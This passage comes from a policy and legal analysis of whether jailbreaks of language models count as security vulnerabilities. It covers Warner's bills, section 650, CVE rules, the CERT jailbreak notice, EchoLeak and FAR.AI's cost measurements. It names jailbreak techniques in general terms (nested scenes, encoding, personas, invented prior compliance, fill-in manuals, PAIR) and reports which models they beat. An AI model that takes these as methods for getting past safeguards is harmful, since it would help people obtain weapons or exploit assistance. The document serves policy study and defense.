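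Vassilev and colleagues compare SQL injection with attacks on language models because instructions and data share a channel in both. The comparison fits indirect prompt injection very well, and Khanna sensibly applies it there. It fits a plain jailbreak less well, because users are supposed to give a chatbot instructions. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide which of the user's instructions to refuse.

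A jailbreak can be a security flaw even when the model works as built, but the unwanted behavior alone does not show which security property the jailbreak breached.

### Restricted capabilities and confidentiality

Confidentiality may be a better fit than integrity, at least for systems like Fable 5. The statute protects "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", which need not concern secrets. A member of the public who jailbreaks Fable 5 for its cyber capabilities obtains something Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Conventional security calls this privilege escalation, one of the most common kinds of software flaw, in which someone with a limited account acquires the powers of a more trusted one.

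The argument that a bypass breaches confidentiality is weaker for weapons instructions that the model learned from public web pages. The developer restricts what its service will disclose, but the information was never the developer's secret, and the attacker might find at least some of it elsewhere.

Calling this a breach of confidentiality also stretches the word "information". Someone who gets a model to write an exploit receives work that did not exist before the request, which is more like running a machine without permission than reading a private file. A person who unlocks the paid features of a program with a forged license code also gets something the owner withheld, but most people would call that piracy, not a failure of the program's confidentiality. A jailbreak that opens a reserved capability seems to me to fall between piracy and privilege escalation, and closer to privilege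 escalation when the developer restricted the capability because it is dangerous.

### Who is harmed

The victims of a conventional attack usually own or use the system. Heartbleed exposed the passwords of people who logged in to affected servers, and Log4Shell endangered the organizations that ran Log4j. When someone jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon, the developer's system keeps working, other customers lose nothing, and the user gets the help they wanted. Anyone harmed by the weapon may never have used the model.

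The CERT Coordination Center notice describes the impact of the two jailbreaks entirely in terms of what an attacker could produce with them: instructions concerning drugs and weapons, phishing emails and malicious code. It mentions no lost data or interrupted service. It calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but warns that a motivated attacker could use them to do a variety of harm.

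A flaw that harms strangers rather than the system's owner can still be a security flaw. For example, some servers that look up internet addresses accept queries from anyone. An attacker can send such a server a small query with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server then sends the victim a much larger reply. If enough servers do this at once, the victim's connection fails. The servers are working as designed and their owners may notice nothing, but security specialists still want them fixed.

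In that example, though, the stranger's computer loses availability, so the traditional properties still describe the damage. The same is true if a jailbroken model writes an exploit and a criminal uses it on a hospital's network. But the properties don't describe the damage from a chemical weapon, which injures people's bodies. The term "artificial intelligence safety incident" in Warner's bill suits this case better. It means an event that materially increases the risk of an AI system's operation endangering life, health, property or the environment. The bill would require NIST's incident database to distinguish these from security incidents.

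The contrast in victims is less sharp for agents, which can act on other systems. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a user may manipulate an agent into misusing its tools, for example by running the user's commands on the database of the company that operates the agent. The user may use the same tricks as someone who wants weapons instructions, but the victim is the company, and unauthorized changes to its records would clearly breach integrity.

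### NIST's category for misuse

NIST's catalog gives jailbreaks their own category. For predictive AI, such as systems that classify images or forecast sales, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the traditional properties of confidentiality (which they call "privacy"), integrity and availability. For generative AI they add "misuse enablement", in which an attacker tries to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". These restrictions include system prompts and safety training. Cisco, which employed two of the catalog's authors, says the previous edition already had this category.

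The category applies whatever the owner has forbidden. NIST's catalog gives the reason: attackers use much the same techniques whatever misuse a developer is trying to prevent. NIST therefore doesn't have to decide which restrictions deserve protection, but a jailbreak used to get help making nerve agents falls into the same category as one used to get a rude poem.

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, so one technique can appear in several categories, and prompt injection appears in all four. NIST also counts fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals as an attack, and mentions that this can be done with openly available weights. A person can therefore carry out an "attack" in NIST's sense on a file on their own laptop, without breaching anyone's security.

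By adding the extra category, NIST concedes that confidentiality, integrity and availability are not enough to describe what attackers want from generative AI. The concession is clearer because NIST's definition of an integrity violation was already broad enough to cover jailbreaks, yet the catalog still lists them separately.

It is less clear that NIST regards resistance to misuse as a fourth property of security. In its catalog, NIST calls the traditional three the main types of violation that people consider in analyzing a system's security. It says that resisting these attacks may also matter "beyond the remit of security", and gives AI safety as an example. It leaves the exact relationship between security and AI safety to future work, and disclaims any legal effect. Supporters of Warner's clause can fairly say that NIST lists jailbreaks alongside data theft in a catalog of attacks,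 and opponents can fairly reply that NIST needed a new category because a jailbreak is a different sort of thing.

NIST's newer work tends to treat misuse separately from security. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) is a project to adapt the agency's standard list of security controls to AI. DHInsights reports that each overlay will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI models and the infrastructure around them. NIST covers misuse in a separate draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. On the project's page, last updated in January 2026, NIST says that developers could benefit from a document linking the security controls to the practices in that guide, but that it would do this work only if resources allow.

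A broader draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject by an organization's aim: securing its own AI systems, using AI for defense, or withstanding attacks that others carry out with AI. Under this division, a company whose assistant leaks email has a problem securing its own AI, while a company targeted by a criminal with a jailbroken model has to withstand an AI-enabled attack, even though the safeguard that failed belongs to someone else.

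Warner's bill cites the 2025 catalog by number in its list of examples. It therefore includes misuse enablement in a definition that still depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability, although NIST has so far kept misuse enablement separate from those three properties.

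## How bills, statutes and registries define a vulnerability

Under Warner's bill, an AI security vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit "to subvert, without authorization, the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system. The bill lists six examples of techniques: data poisoning, evasion attacks (inputs built to make a model misjudge what it receives), privacy-based attacks, model theft or extraction, attacks on safety, alignment or access control mechanisms, and the attacks in NIST's 2025 catalog or its successors. A jailbreak that gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot clearly matches one of these examples, but it is much less clear whether it meets the definition itself.

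### The duties that depend on the definition

As the bill stands, its definition would create duties for federal agencies but none for companies. NIST and CISA would have 180 days from enactment to start updating the NVD and CVE. Both agencies would also have to identify any characteristics of AI vulnerabilities that make the existing lists unsuitable, and develop separate procedures for those vulnerabilities. Whoever drafted that requirement evidently expected that some AI flaws would not fit the lists.

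NIST would also have 30 days to begin reviewing, with CISA and outside participants, whether the voluntary standards for reporting flaws suit AI. If the review finds that they don't, the government would have to start revising its own reporting rules, including Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires civilian federal agencies to accept reports from the public about flaws in their systems. An agency that runs a chatbot might then have to accept reports of jailbreaks too.

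Another provision concerns the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies jointly decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence work. The agencies would have 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle AI security vulnerabilities and whether it would overwhelm vendors with notices. If jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, an intelligence agency that discovers one in an American model might have to submit it for review before keeping it secret.

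The bill's requirements for developers depend on other definitions. A "frontier" model is one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Before releasing one, its provider would have to enter it in a NIST registry and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days ahead. A provider that released a model without giving this access would have seven days after being notified to withdraw it and provide access before the Attorney General could act. These requirements do not depend on how well the model's safeguards work, so a company could meet them all with a model that is easy to jailbreak.

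Jailbreaks could also reach the government through the bill's incident database, which has its own definitions. NIST would have to identify the causes of each incident, and the U.S. Senate text lists misuse of the system as a possible cause. The bill would require NIST to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, but not before publishing a security incident. A developer might therefore want NIST to classify a jailbreak as a safety incident.

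S. 5061 has no cosponsors and has seen no action since Warner introduced it, according to FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics. Warner has since pressed for a different bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported that he and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Warner planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and predicted that he would fail. A week later, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that an objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill.

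### Whether the examples widen the definition

The grammar supports a narrow reading. The phrase "including through techniques such as" modifies the verb "subvert", so each example is a way of subverting confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attack that subverts none of the three falls outside the definition, even if it closely resembles an example. The Supreme Court read "including" this way in *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941), as introducing an illustration of a general principle.

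Suppose a subscriber jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a nerve agent. This breaches none of the three properties as conventionally understood. If the general words control, the jailbreak has exposed no vulnerability, even though it circumvented a safety mechanism.

The broad answer relies on a familiar rule of interpretation, that courts should avoid a reading that makes some of a statute's words redundant. On this view, Congress would have had no reason to list attacks on safety mechanisms if defeating such a mechanism did not count as subverting an AI system. Circumventing a safeguard would therefore be enough, and the nerve agent jailbreak would qualify without further proof.

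That argument is weaker than it looks, because the clause still covers many attacks under the narrow reading. Someone who poisons a hosted model's training data until the model stops refusing requests has degraded a safety mechanism and breached the model's integrity. A customer who gets a company's agent to bypass its restrictions and corrupt its own stored instructions has circumvented a safety mechanism and also breached integrity. The narrow reading excludes only cases like the nerve agent example, in which all the harm happens outside the system.

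Supporters of the broad reading have a better argument based on the meaning of "integrity". The bill does not tie the word to the federal definition in title 44, but it cites NIST's catalog, whose definition of an integrity violation fits jailbreaks closely. A judge who used the catalog's definition could find that the nerve agent jailbreak subverts integrity, without using the example to stretch the word's meaning. The same catalog classifies jailbreaks under misuse enablement, which weakens the argument, but it still looks like the most promising one for including them.

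Courts may never rule on whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Nobody would have to pay a fine or fix anything because it does, so it is hard to see who could sue. In practice, NIST and CISA would decide. They could accept the broad reading and still keep jailbreaks out of the NVD and CVE by finding those lists unsuitable and setting up something else.

The bill's wording also leaves a gap for a much more conventional attack. Its definition of a security incident covers manipulation that harms an AI system "or adjacent system", but its definition of a vulnerability covers only harm to an AI system. When hidden text makes an assistant leak its user's email, the breach of confidentiality arguably happens in the mailbox, which may be a separate product from a separate company. Read strictly, the bill would treat the leak as a security incident but would not treat the weakness behind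 it as a security vulnerability. Most readers would avoid this result by treating the assistant's access to the mailbox as part of the AI system, but adding "or adjacent system" to the definition of a vulnerability would be simpler.

### Whether a paying user is a third party

The definition doesn't identify the first and second parties. If they are the developer and the customer, as in a contract, a third party is anyone else, which would include the stranger who hides instructions in an email but not the subscriber who jailbreaks the model. People who work in security often use "third party" more loosely to mean anyone other than a system's maker or operator, which would include the subscriber.

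Warner's earlier bill on the subject, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), used "third party" in its definitions of both a vulnerability and a security incident. The 2026 bill keeps the term for vulnerabilities. Its definition of an incident instead refers to an "unauthorized party" for the extraction of information and specifies no attacker for manipulation. Courts often presume that such a difference is deliberate, in which case a vulnerability would involve a narrower group of attackers than an incident does. But the drafters are at least as likely to have revised one definition without updating the other.

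The phrase may not exclude much anyway, because the test is whether a third party *could* exploit the weakness. A prompt that works for a subscriber also works for someone who steals the subscriber's key, and the thief is a third party on any reading. The weakness therefore qualifies even if only paying customers have exploited it so far, and the test excludes only weaknesses that no outsider could ever exploit.

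"Without authorization" is easier to apply to hosted models. Subscribers have permission to use the model, but the definition requires authorization for the subversion itself, and developers' terms of use commonly forbid bypassing safeguards. People who remove the refusals from their own downloaded copies usually need no authorization. An outsider could do the same to a copy on someone else's server, but only after breaking into the server, and the weakness would then be in the server.

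### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Warner introduced the 2024 bill, S. 4230, on May 1 of that year with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Its general definition of an AI security vulnerability matches the 2026 bill's word for word. Most of the changes are in the examples and in the definitions of an incident.

| | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in both bills | Data poisoning, evasion, privacy-based attacks | Data poisoning, evasion, privacy-based attacks |
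| Techniques in one bill only | Abuse attacks | Model theft or extraction; attacks on safety, alignment or access control mechanisms; attacks in NIST's 2025 catalog or a successor |
| Attacker in a security incident | Third party | Unauthorized party for extraction; nobody specified for manipulation |
| Safety incident | Event that increases the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment | Event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment |

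The four techniques in the 2024 bill match the four headings in an earlier edition of NIST's catalog, published that January. NIST used "abuse" chiefly to mean planting false material in a source such as a web page, so that an AI system would absorb it and serve the attacker's purpose. That is closer to indirect prompt injection than to a jailbreak. The bill left "abuse" undefined, so a reader who took the word in its everyday sense might have included jailbreaks, but nothing in the 2024 list clearly covers a user who persuades a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The 2026 list clearly covers this case, subject to the doubts about how much a list of examples can do.

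The bill's reference to NIST's catalog extends to any successor publication, so NIST could add techniques to the list by revising a technical document, without a vote in Congress. The bill would thus give some legal effect to a catalog that NIST wrote as voluntary guidance.

The new definition of a safety incident is narrower than the 2024 one in two ways. It no longer lists psychological harm, which matters for conversations about suicide and self-harm, though the term "health" may well cover the worst of them. It also requires the increase in risk to be material, and NIST would have 180 days to publish nonbinding examples of what that means. Under the 2024 wording, any increase in risk was enough, so nearly every successful jailbreak for dangerous information could have counted as an incident.

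The 2024 bill died in committee when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct and as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. Congress did enact one of the 2024 bill's proposals, an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the NSA, in section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025. The 2026 bill would make that center the office that receives frontier models before release. The 2024 bill's proposals for the NVD and CVE did not become law, and S. 5061 repeats them almost word for word.

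The House had its own bill in 2024, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, sponsored by Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat. It would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD and study voluntary reporting of incidents. The House science committee approved the bill that September, but it never became law.

By 2026 the drafters were also worried about ordinary software, because AI systems now find flaws in it so quickly that the registries may not keep up. S. 5061 would therefore have NIST plan a reform of the NVD, use advanced AI to characterize the flaws, and advise on which ones to fix first. Registry staff already struggling with flaws in ordinary software might not want to take on jailbreaks as well, particularly if researchers can produce new jailbreaks by rewording old ones.

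### Defeating a security control

US law already defines a security vulnerability in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, which defines the terms used in CISA's work. The definition covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control. It doesn't mention a third party or list techniques. On first reading, it seems to cover jailbreaks, since a safety classifier is a control and a jailbreak defeats it.

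But the same section defines a security control by its purpose, which is to protect against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. Account checks qualify because they keep unauthorized users out of a system. A classifier that looks for hidden instructions in the web pages an assistant reads also qualifies. A classifier that blocks instructions for a nerve agent doesn't, because it protects people rather than an information system, so the flaw that lets a jailbreak through is not a security vulnerability under section 650.

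Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are a harder case. They stop the model from writing exploits, which harm information systems, though usually not the system the classifiers belong to. The statutory wording does not require a control to be part of the system it protects. Read literally, it makes a cyber classifier a security control and the flaw that lets a jailbreak past it a security vulnerability. A court might well reject this reading as strained, since people ordinarily think of security controls as defenses of the system they belong to. If the literal reading is right, existing law covers a jailbreak used to obtain malware but not one used to obtain instructions for a nerve agent, a distinction that is hard to defend as policy.

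Congress also excluded from section 650's definition of a cybersecurity threat any action that solely involves breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer license. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a rude poem has arguably done only that. The definition of a vulnerability has no such exclusion, because it concerns the flaw and not the conduct of the person who exploits it.

Warner's definition would apply only within his own bill and would leave section 650 unchanged. CISA would then work with both definitions. Section 650's depends on the purpose of the control, while Warner's depends on the effect of the attack. An ordinary weapons jailbreak is fairly clearly not a vulnerability under section 650, but it would be one under a disputed reading of Warner's bill.

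His companion bill, the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, or SAFE AI Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), avoids the problem by not mentioning confidentiality, integrity or availability. It would forbid anyone to deliberately make, import or offer to the public a product meant for "circumventing, removing or tampering with a technical control". The wording closely follows the copyright law that bans tools for breaking the digital locks on films and games. A court would only need to know what the control was for and what the maker designed or marketed the tool to do.

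The ban is much narrower than Warner's press release suggests. The bill defines a "technical control" only as one that prevents a publicly released model from generating child pornography, and it covers only models that produce realistic images or video. It would not cover a tool for getting nerve agent instructions out of a chatbot. The ban applies to people who supply circumvention tools, and the bill has no separate ban on using one.

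Developers could sue suppliers whose tools subvert their controls, and could choose $50,000 in statutory damages instead of proving their losses. The bill would also let a person sue if a developer's failure to build "sufficiently robust" controls allowed someone to generate such material with that person's likeness. It is unclear how this second kind of suit would work, because damages depend on a violation and the bill doesn't separately require robust controls. Still, unlike S. 5061, this bill creates consequences for developers whose safeguards are weak.

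### What the CVE Program accepts

The CVE Program's definition is broader than either federal one. Under program rules that took effect in August 2024, a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Alternatively, it is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy.

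Jailbreaks might qualify as vulnerabilities under the second formulation. Anthropic's rule that only vetted partners may use Mythos 5's cyber capabilities looks like a security policy, since it restricts who may use something dangerous. The program's examples of a security impact include an increase in an attacker's access, and a member of the public who gets past Fable 5's cyber classifiers has gained access in a fairly ordinary sense. A rule that no user may have instructions for a nerve agent is closer to a content policy, because an attacker who breaks it does not gain access reserved for trusted users. A jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber classifiers therefore probably qualifies under the CVE definition, while a jailbreak of a classifier that blocks weapons instructions may or may not.

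The organizations that assign the numbers have considerable discretion over such cases, and many of them make the products concerned. Under the rules, they are not to base a decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI. A company therefore cannot refuse a number merely because the flaw is in a language model, but it can refuse because it sees no violation of a security policy.

CVE numbers have been assigned most readily to attacks that harm the user. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that its finders called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak data from the recipient's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install, so the CVE Program evidently accepts flaws in hosted AI services. But EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection that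 obviously breached confidentiality, and it fits every definition that Congress or the CVE Program has used.

CVE-2024-5184, a record from June 2024, comes much closer to describing a jailbreak. It concerns EmailGPT, a service that used OpenAI's models to help people write email in their browser. According to the record, a user could take over the service's logic with a direct prompt and extract its built-in instructions, and the service would also answer malicious requests for harmful information. Synopsys, the company that found the flaw, assigned the CVE number itself. The record shows that a CVE entry can include a request for harmful content. It is weaker evidence that such a request would be enough to get a number on its own, because the leak of the instructions was a conventional reason to assign one.

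### A registered jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center notice of April 2025, VU#667211, is the better test because both flaws in it are purely jailbreaks. The center published them in a "Vulnerability Note", the same format it uses for software flaws, without any special authority from Congress. It gave them its own numbers, and the notice lists no CVE identifier for either.

The notice describes a second jailbreak, in which a user asked the model how it should *not* answer a certain kind of question, then alternated between ordinary prompts and forbidden ones. The center found that the jailbreak using nested scenes worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The second method worked on all of them except Meta's.

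The center described the weakness as systemic because nearly identical wording worked on so many services. Such a weakness is awkward to record in a registry organized by product. Companies that build their models separately do not share faulty code the way users of Log4j did, so an assigner following the usual practice would probably give each product its own number. Two jailbreaks could then need up to fifteen entries, though Copilot's reliance on OpenAI's models might reduce the count. A single notice for the whole group was probably more useful to readers.

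The center followed the usual process for coordinated disclosure. It notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25. Most of the companies had about seven weeks to respond, while X had 17 days. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry among the vendors' responses.

According to the notice, various vendors sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it prints only one statement, DeepSeek's denial. The center listed the status of each of the other six companies as "Unknown" and noted that it had received no statement from them. Customers could not learn from the notice whether Claude or Gemini still had the weakness.

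The center listed the jailbreaks despite their low severity. It was concerned that they could help an attacker, and that someone could use a legitimate AI service as a proxy to hide malicious activity. Its decision to publish suggests that CISA, which sponsors the center, could have jailbreaks recorded and the makers of the affected AI systems notified without waiting for Warner's bill. The bill could make this a regular task, but it would not require any of the six companies to respond.

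## Whether a jailbreak can be patched like a software flaw

Vulnerability law assumes that somebody can locate a flaw, reproduce it, fix it and declare it closed. All four were possible with Log4Shell. The flaw was in one component, anyone could trigger it with the same kind of text, and installing Apache's final release removed it. A jailbreak can be located and reproduced only loosely, and fixed only for a while. It can rarely be declared closed, because an attacker whose prompt stops working can often reword it.

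### Locating and reproducing a jailbreak

A developer who receives a report of a jailbreak can see which prompt worked and which safeguards missed it, but has no faulty line of code to correct. If Wei and colleagues are right, the weakness comes from conflicts and gaps in training, whose effects are spread across billions of weights. A few bypasses can be traced to a specific flaw, as in ordinary software, such as the single encryption key that some companies used for a whole family of models. In other cases, engineers can at least identify the technique. If requests in Base64 get past a filter, for example, engineers can make the filter decode Base64.

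Because a model's answers vary, the same jailbreak prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a prompt works one time in five, an engineer who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing only refusals, while an attacker who tries it 20 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. A patch that cut the rate to one in fifty would look like a complete fix in a short test, but an attacker with 100 attempts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, unless monitoring caught the repeated attempts first.

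Someone also has to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated graders with human reviewers on 600 answers. The graders agreed with the humans 89% of the time but missed almost a quarter of the real jailbreaks.

Outsiders also have more difficulty checking fixes to hosted models. Anyone could download Apache's fix and test it, but the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards at any time. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

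### How long a fix lasts

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But Google says that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides may mean different things by a fix. A developer can quickly train a classifier to recognize a reported attack and its close variants, but changing the model's underlying tendency to comply is a research problem.

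Blocking only the reported wording of a jailbreak achieves little. Timm and colleagues expected published jailbreaks to fail if reused word for word, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts using the same underlying tricks. Many of these worked. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar limit for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. No finite blocklist can stop every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

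A new model can also undo an old model's protection. With an expert's help, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. These stopped working when SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, replaced that model with Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the researchers found at least as many jailbreaks as before. On a security index from F5 Labs, which sells protection for AI systems, Grok's score fell from 70.28 to 45.20 between the same two versions. Old bugs sometimes return in new releases of ordinary software too, but engineers can rerun an old exploit and tell clearly whether the bug is back.

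### A proof that some prompt will always work

A proof published in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026 appears to rule out a permanent fix for jailbreaks. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) concluded that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that can defeat it. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

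In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He begins with an ideal system that has no limit on prompt length or computing power. A policy for such a system forbids infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless padding.

The proof then uses the statement that every program that outputs a particular forbidden prompt is longer than *n* bits. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A programmer could then write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt. The search program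 consists of fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

The reasoning so far is a standard result in the theory of computation. But the statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program for it. The search also runs through the forbidden prompts, which assumes there is some way to recognize them. Vassilev concludes from this result that some prompts evade any policy, but the preprint does not include the step that connects the two. The conclusion also needs a condition that excludes guardrails that block every prompt, because such a guardrail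 is finite and lets no jailbreak through.

For real models, which accept prompts of limited length, Vassilev assumes that a policy has far fewer guardrails than there are potentially hostile prompts, and points out that no organization could test every prompt. Both points are reasonable, but one guardrail can cover an enormous number of prompts, so having fewer guardrails than hostile prompts does not prove that one gets through.

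*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a narrower theorem, which includes the condition that Vassilev's conclusion lacks. A perfect guard, as the paper defines it, must pass every permitted output as well as block every forbidden one. If a model can produce any finite string of text, such a guard exists only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy, because the guard would be that algorithm. A perfect guard is possible for a ban on particular phrases but not for a ban on programs that do harm when run, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will eventually do. Any guard that blocks all harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

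Even this theorem implies little about the errors of a deployed system. Amer and colleagues show that a perfect guard exists in principle for any model with a maximum output length, though no general method can build one for every length. They also show that the average error can be made as small as one likes. For example, a guard could take a finite set of outputs that covers nearly all ordinary use, pass the permitted ones, and block everything else. Fred Cohen similarly proved decades ago that no algorithm can recognize every computer virus, but antivirus software is still useful.

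A proof that a successful prompt exists also doesn't show how much work it takes to find one. Every twelve-digit combination lock has a number that opens it, but a thief who tried one number a second could need more than 30,000 years to find it. Vassilev says that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and that developers can take advantage of this by continually searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding an exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

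### The measured cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictitious manual with gaps for the model to fill;
- 21 additions that make compliance more likely, such as a persona or invented examples of the model having complied before;
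- 17 ways to transform the text, such as encoding it or turning it into an image;
- 6 follow-up messages, which ask for more detail after the first answer.

These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, an experienced tester designed another 500, and the team tried the same 1,500 on every model. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), with 72 requests in each. To limit the expense, the team screened the attacks on small samples of requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

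| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The lower bound of $14,200 comes from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which announced the results. More than three quarters of the expert's hand-designed attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, but more efficiently.

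Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have many universal jailbreaks, even though none turned up in 1,000 random draws. By the usual rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. If the draws were representative of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 of those combinations could be universal jailbreaks. The $14,200 is therefore probably the least an attacker would have to spend on this kind of search, and the true cost could be far higher.

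All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI acknowledges this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and calls its test a floor. The team also did not check whether the models' answers were accurate, so an attacker might gain less from them than the counts of safeguard failures suggest.

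### Why the UK institute succeeded where FAR.AI failed

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's safety report. The institute found some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and apparently did not make the model less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that the institute reported.

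Both results can be true because the tests differed. The institute examined the model before its release on July 9, and FAR.AI tested the public version in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had responded to the institute's findings. FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks, leaving out adaptive ones, in which a person or program studies each refusal and revises the attack, because they cost too much to run across so many requests. One of the omitted methods, boundary point jailbreaking, comes from researchers including Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute.

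Results for slightly older models suggest that a model can resist fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for their resistance to each kind. Grok 4.1 scored 99 against one set of fixed attacks and 38 against PAIR, a method in which a second AI system keeps rewriting the prompt. Gemini 3 went from 95 to 20, and GPT-5 from 99 to 75. Claude 4.5 lost only about 3.5 points, so a strong defense against fixed attacks sometimes extends to adaptive ones. A buyer could not tell from the fixed test alone which models have that broader defense.

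FAR.AI and Davies also use "universal" differently. FAR.AI counted single answers in a chat, whereas Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, uses the word only for a jailbreak that lets someone carry out a harmful process over many interactions with the model. That makes the institute's findings more worrying, although they cover only cyberattacks and come from expert testers.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is consistent with the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. The article gives no figures for this finding, but it does for prompt injection. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight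 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Argon's low figure does not show that Google has repaired the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because resisting instructions hidden in a document is a different task from refusing a user's harmful request.

### The price of a patch

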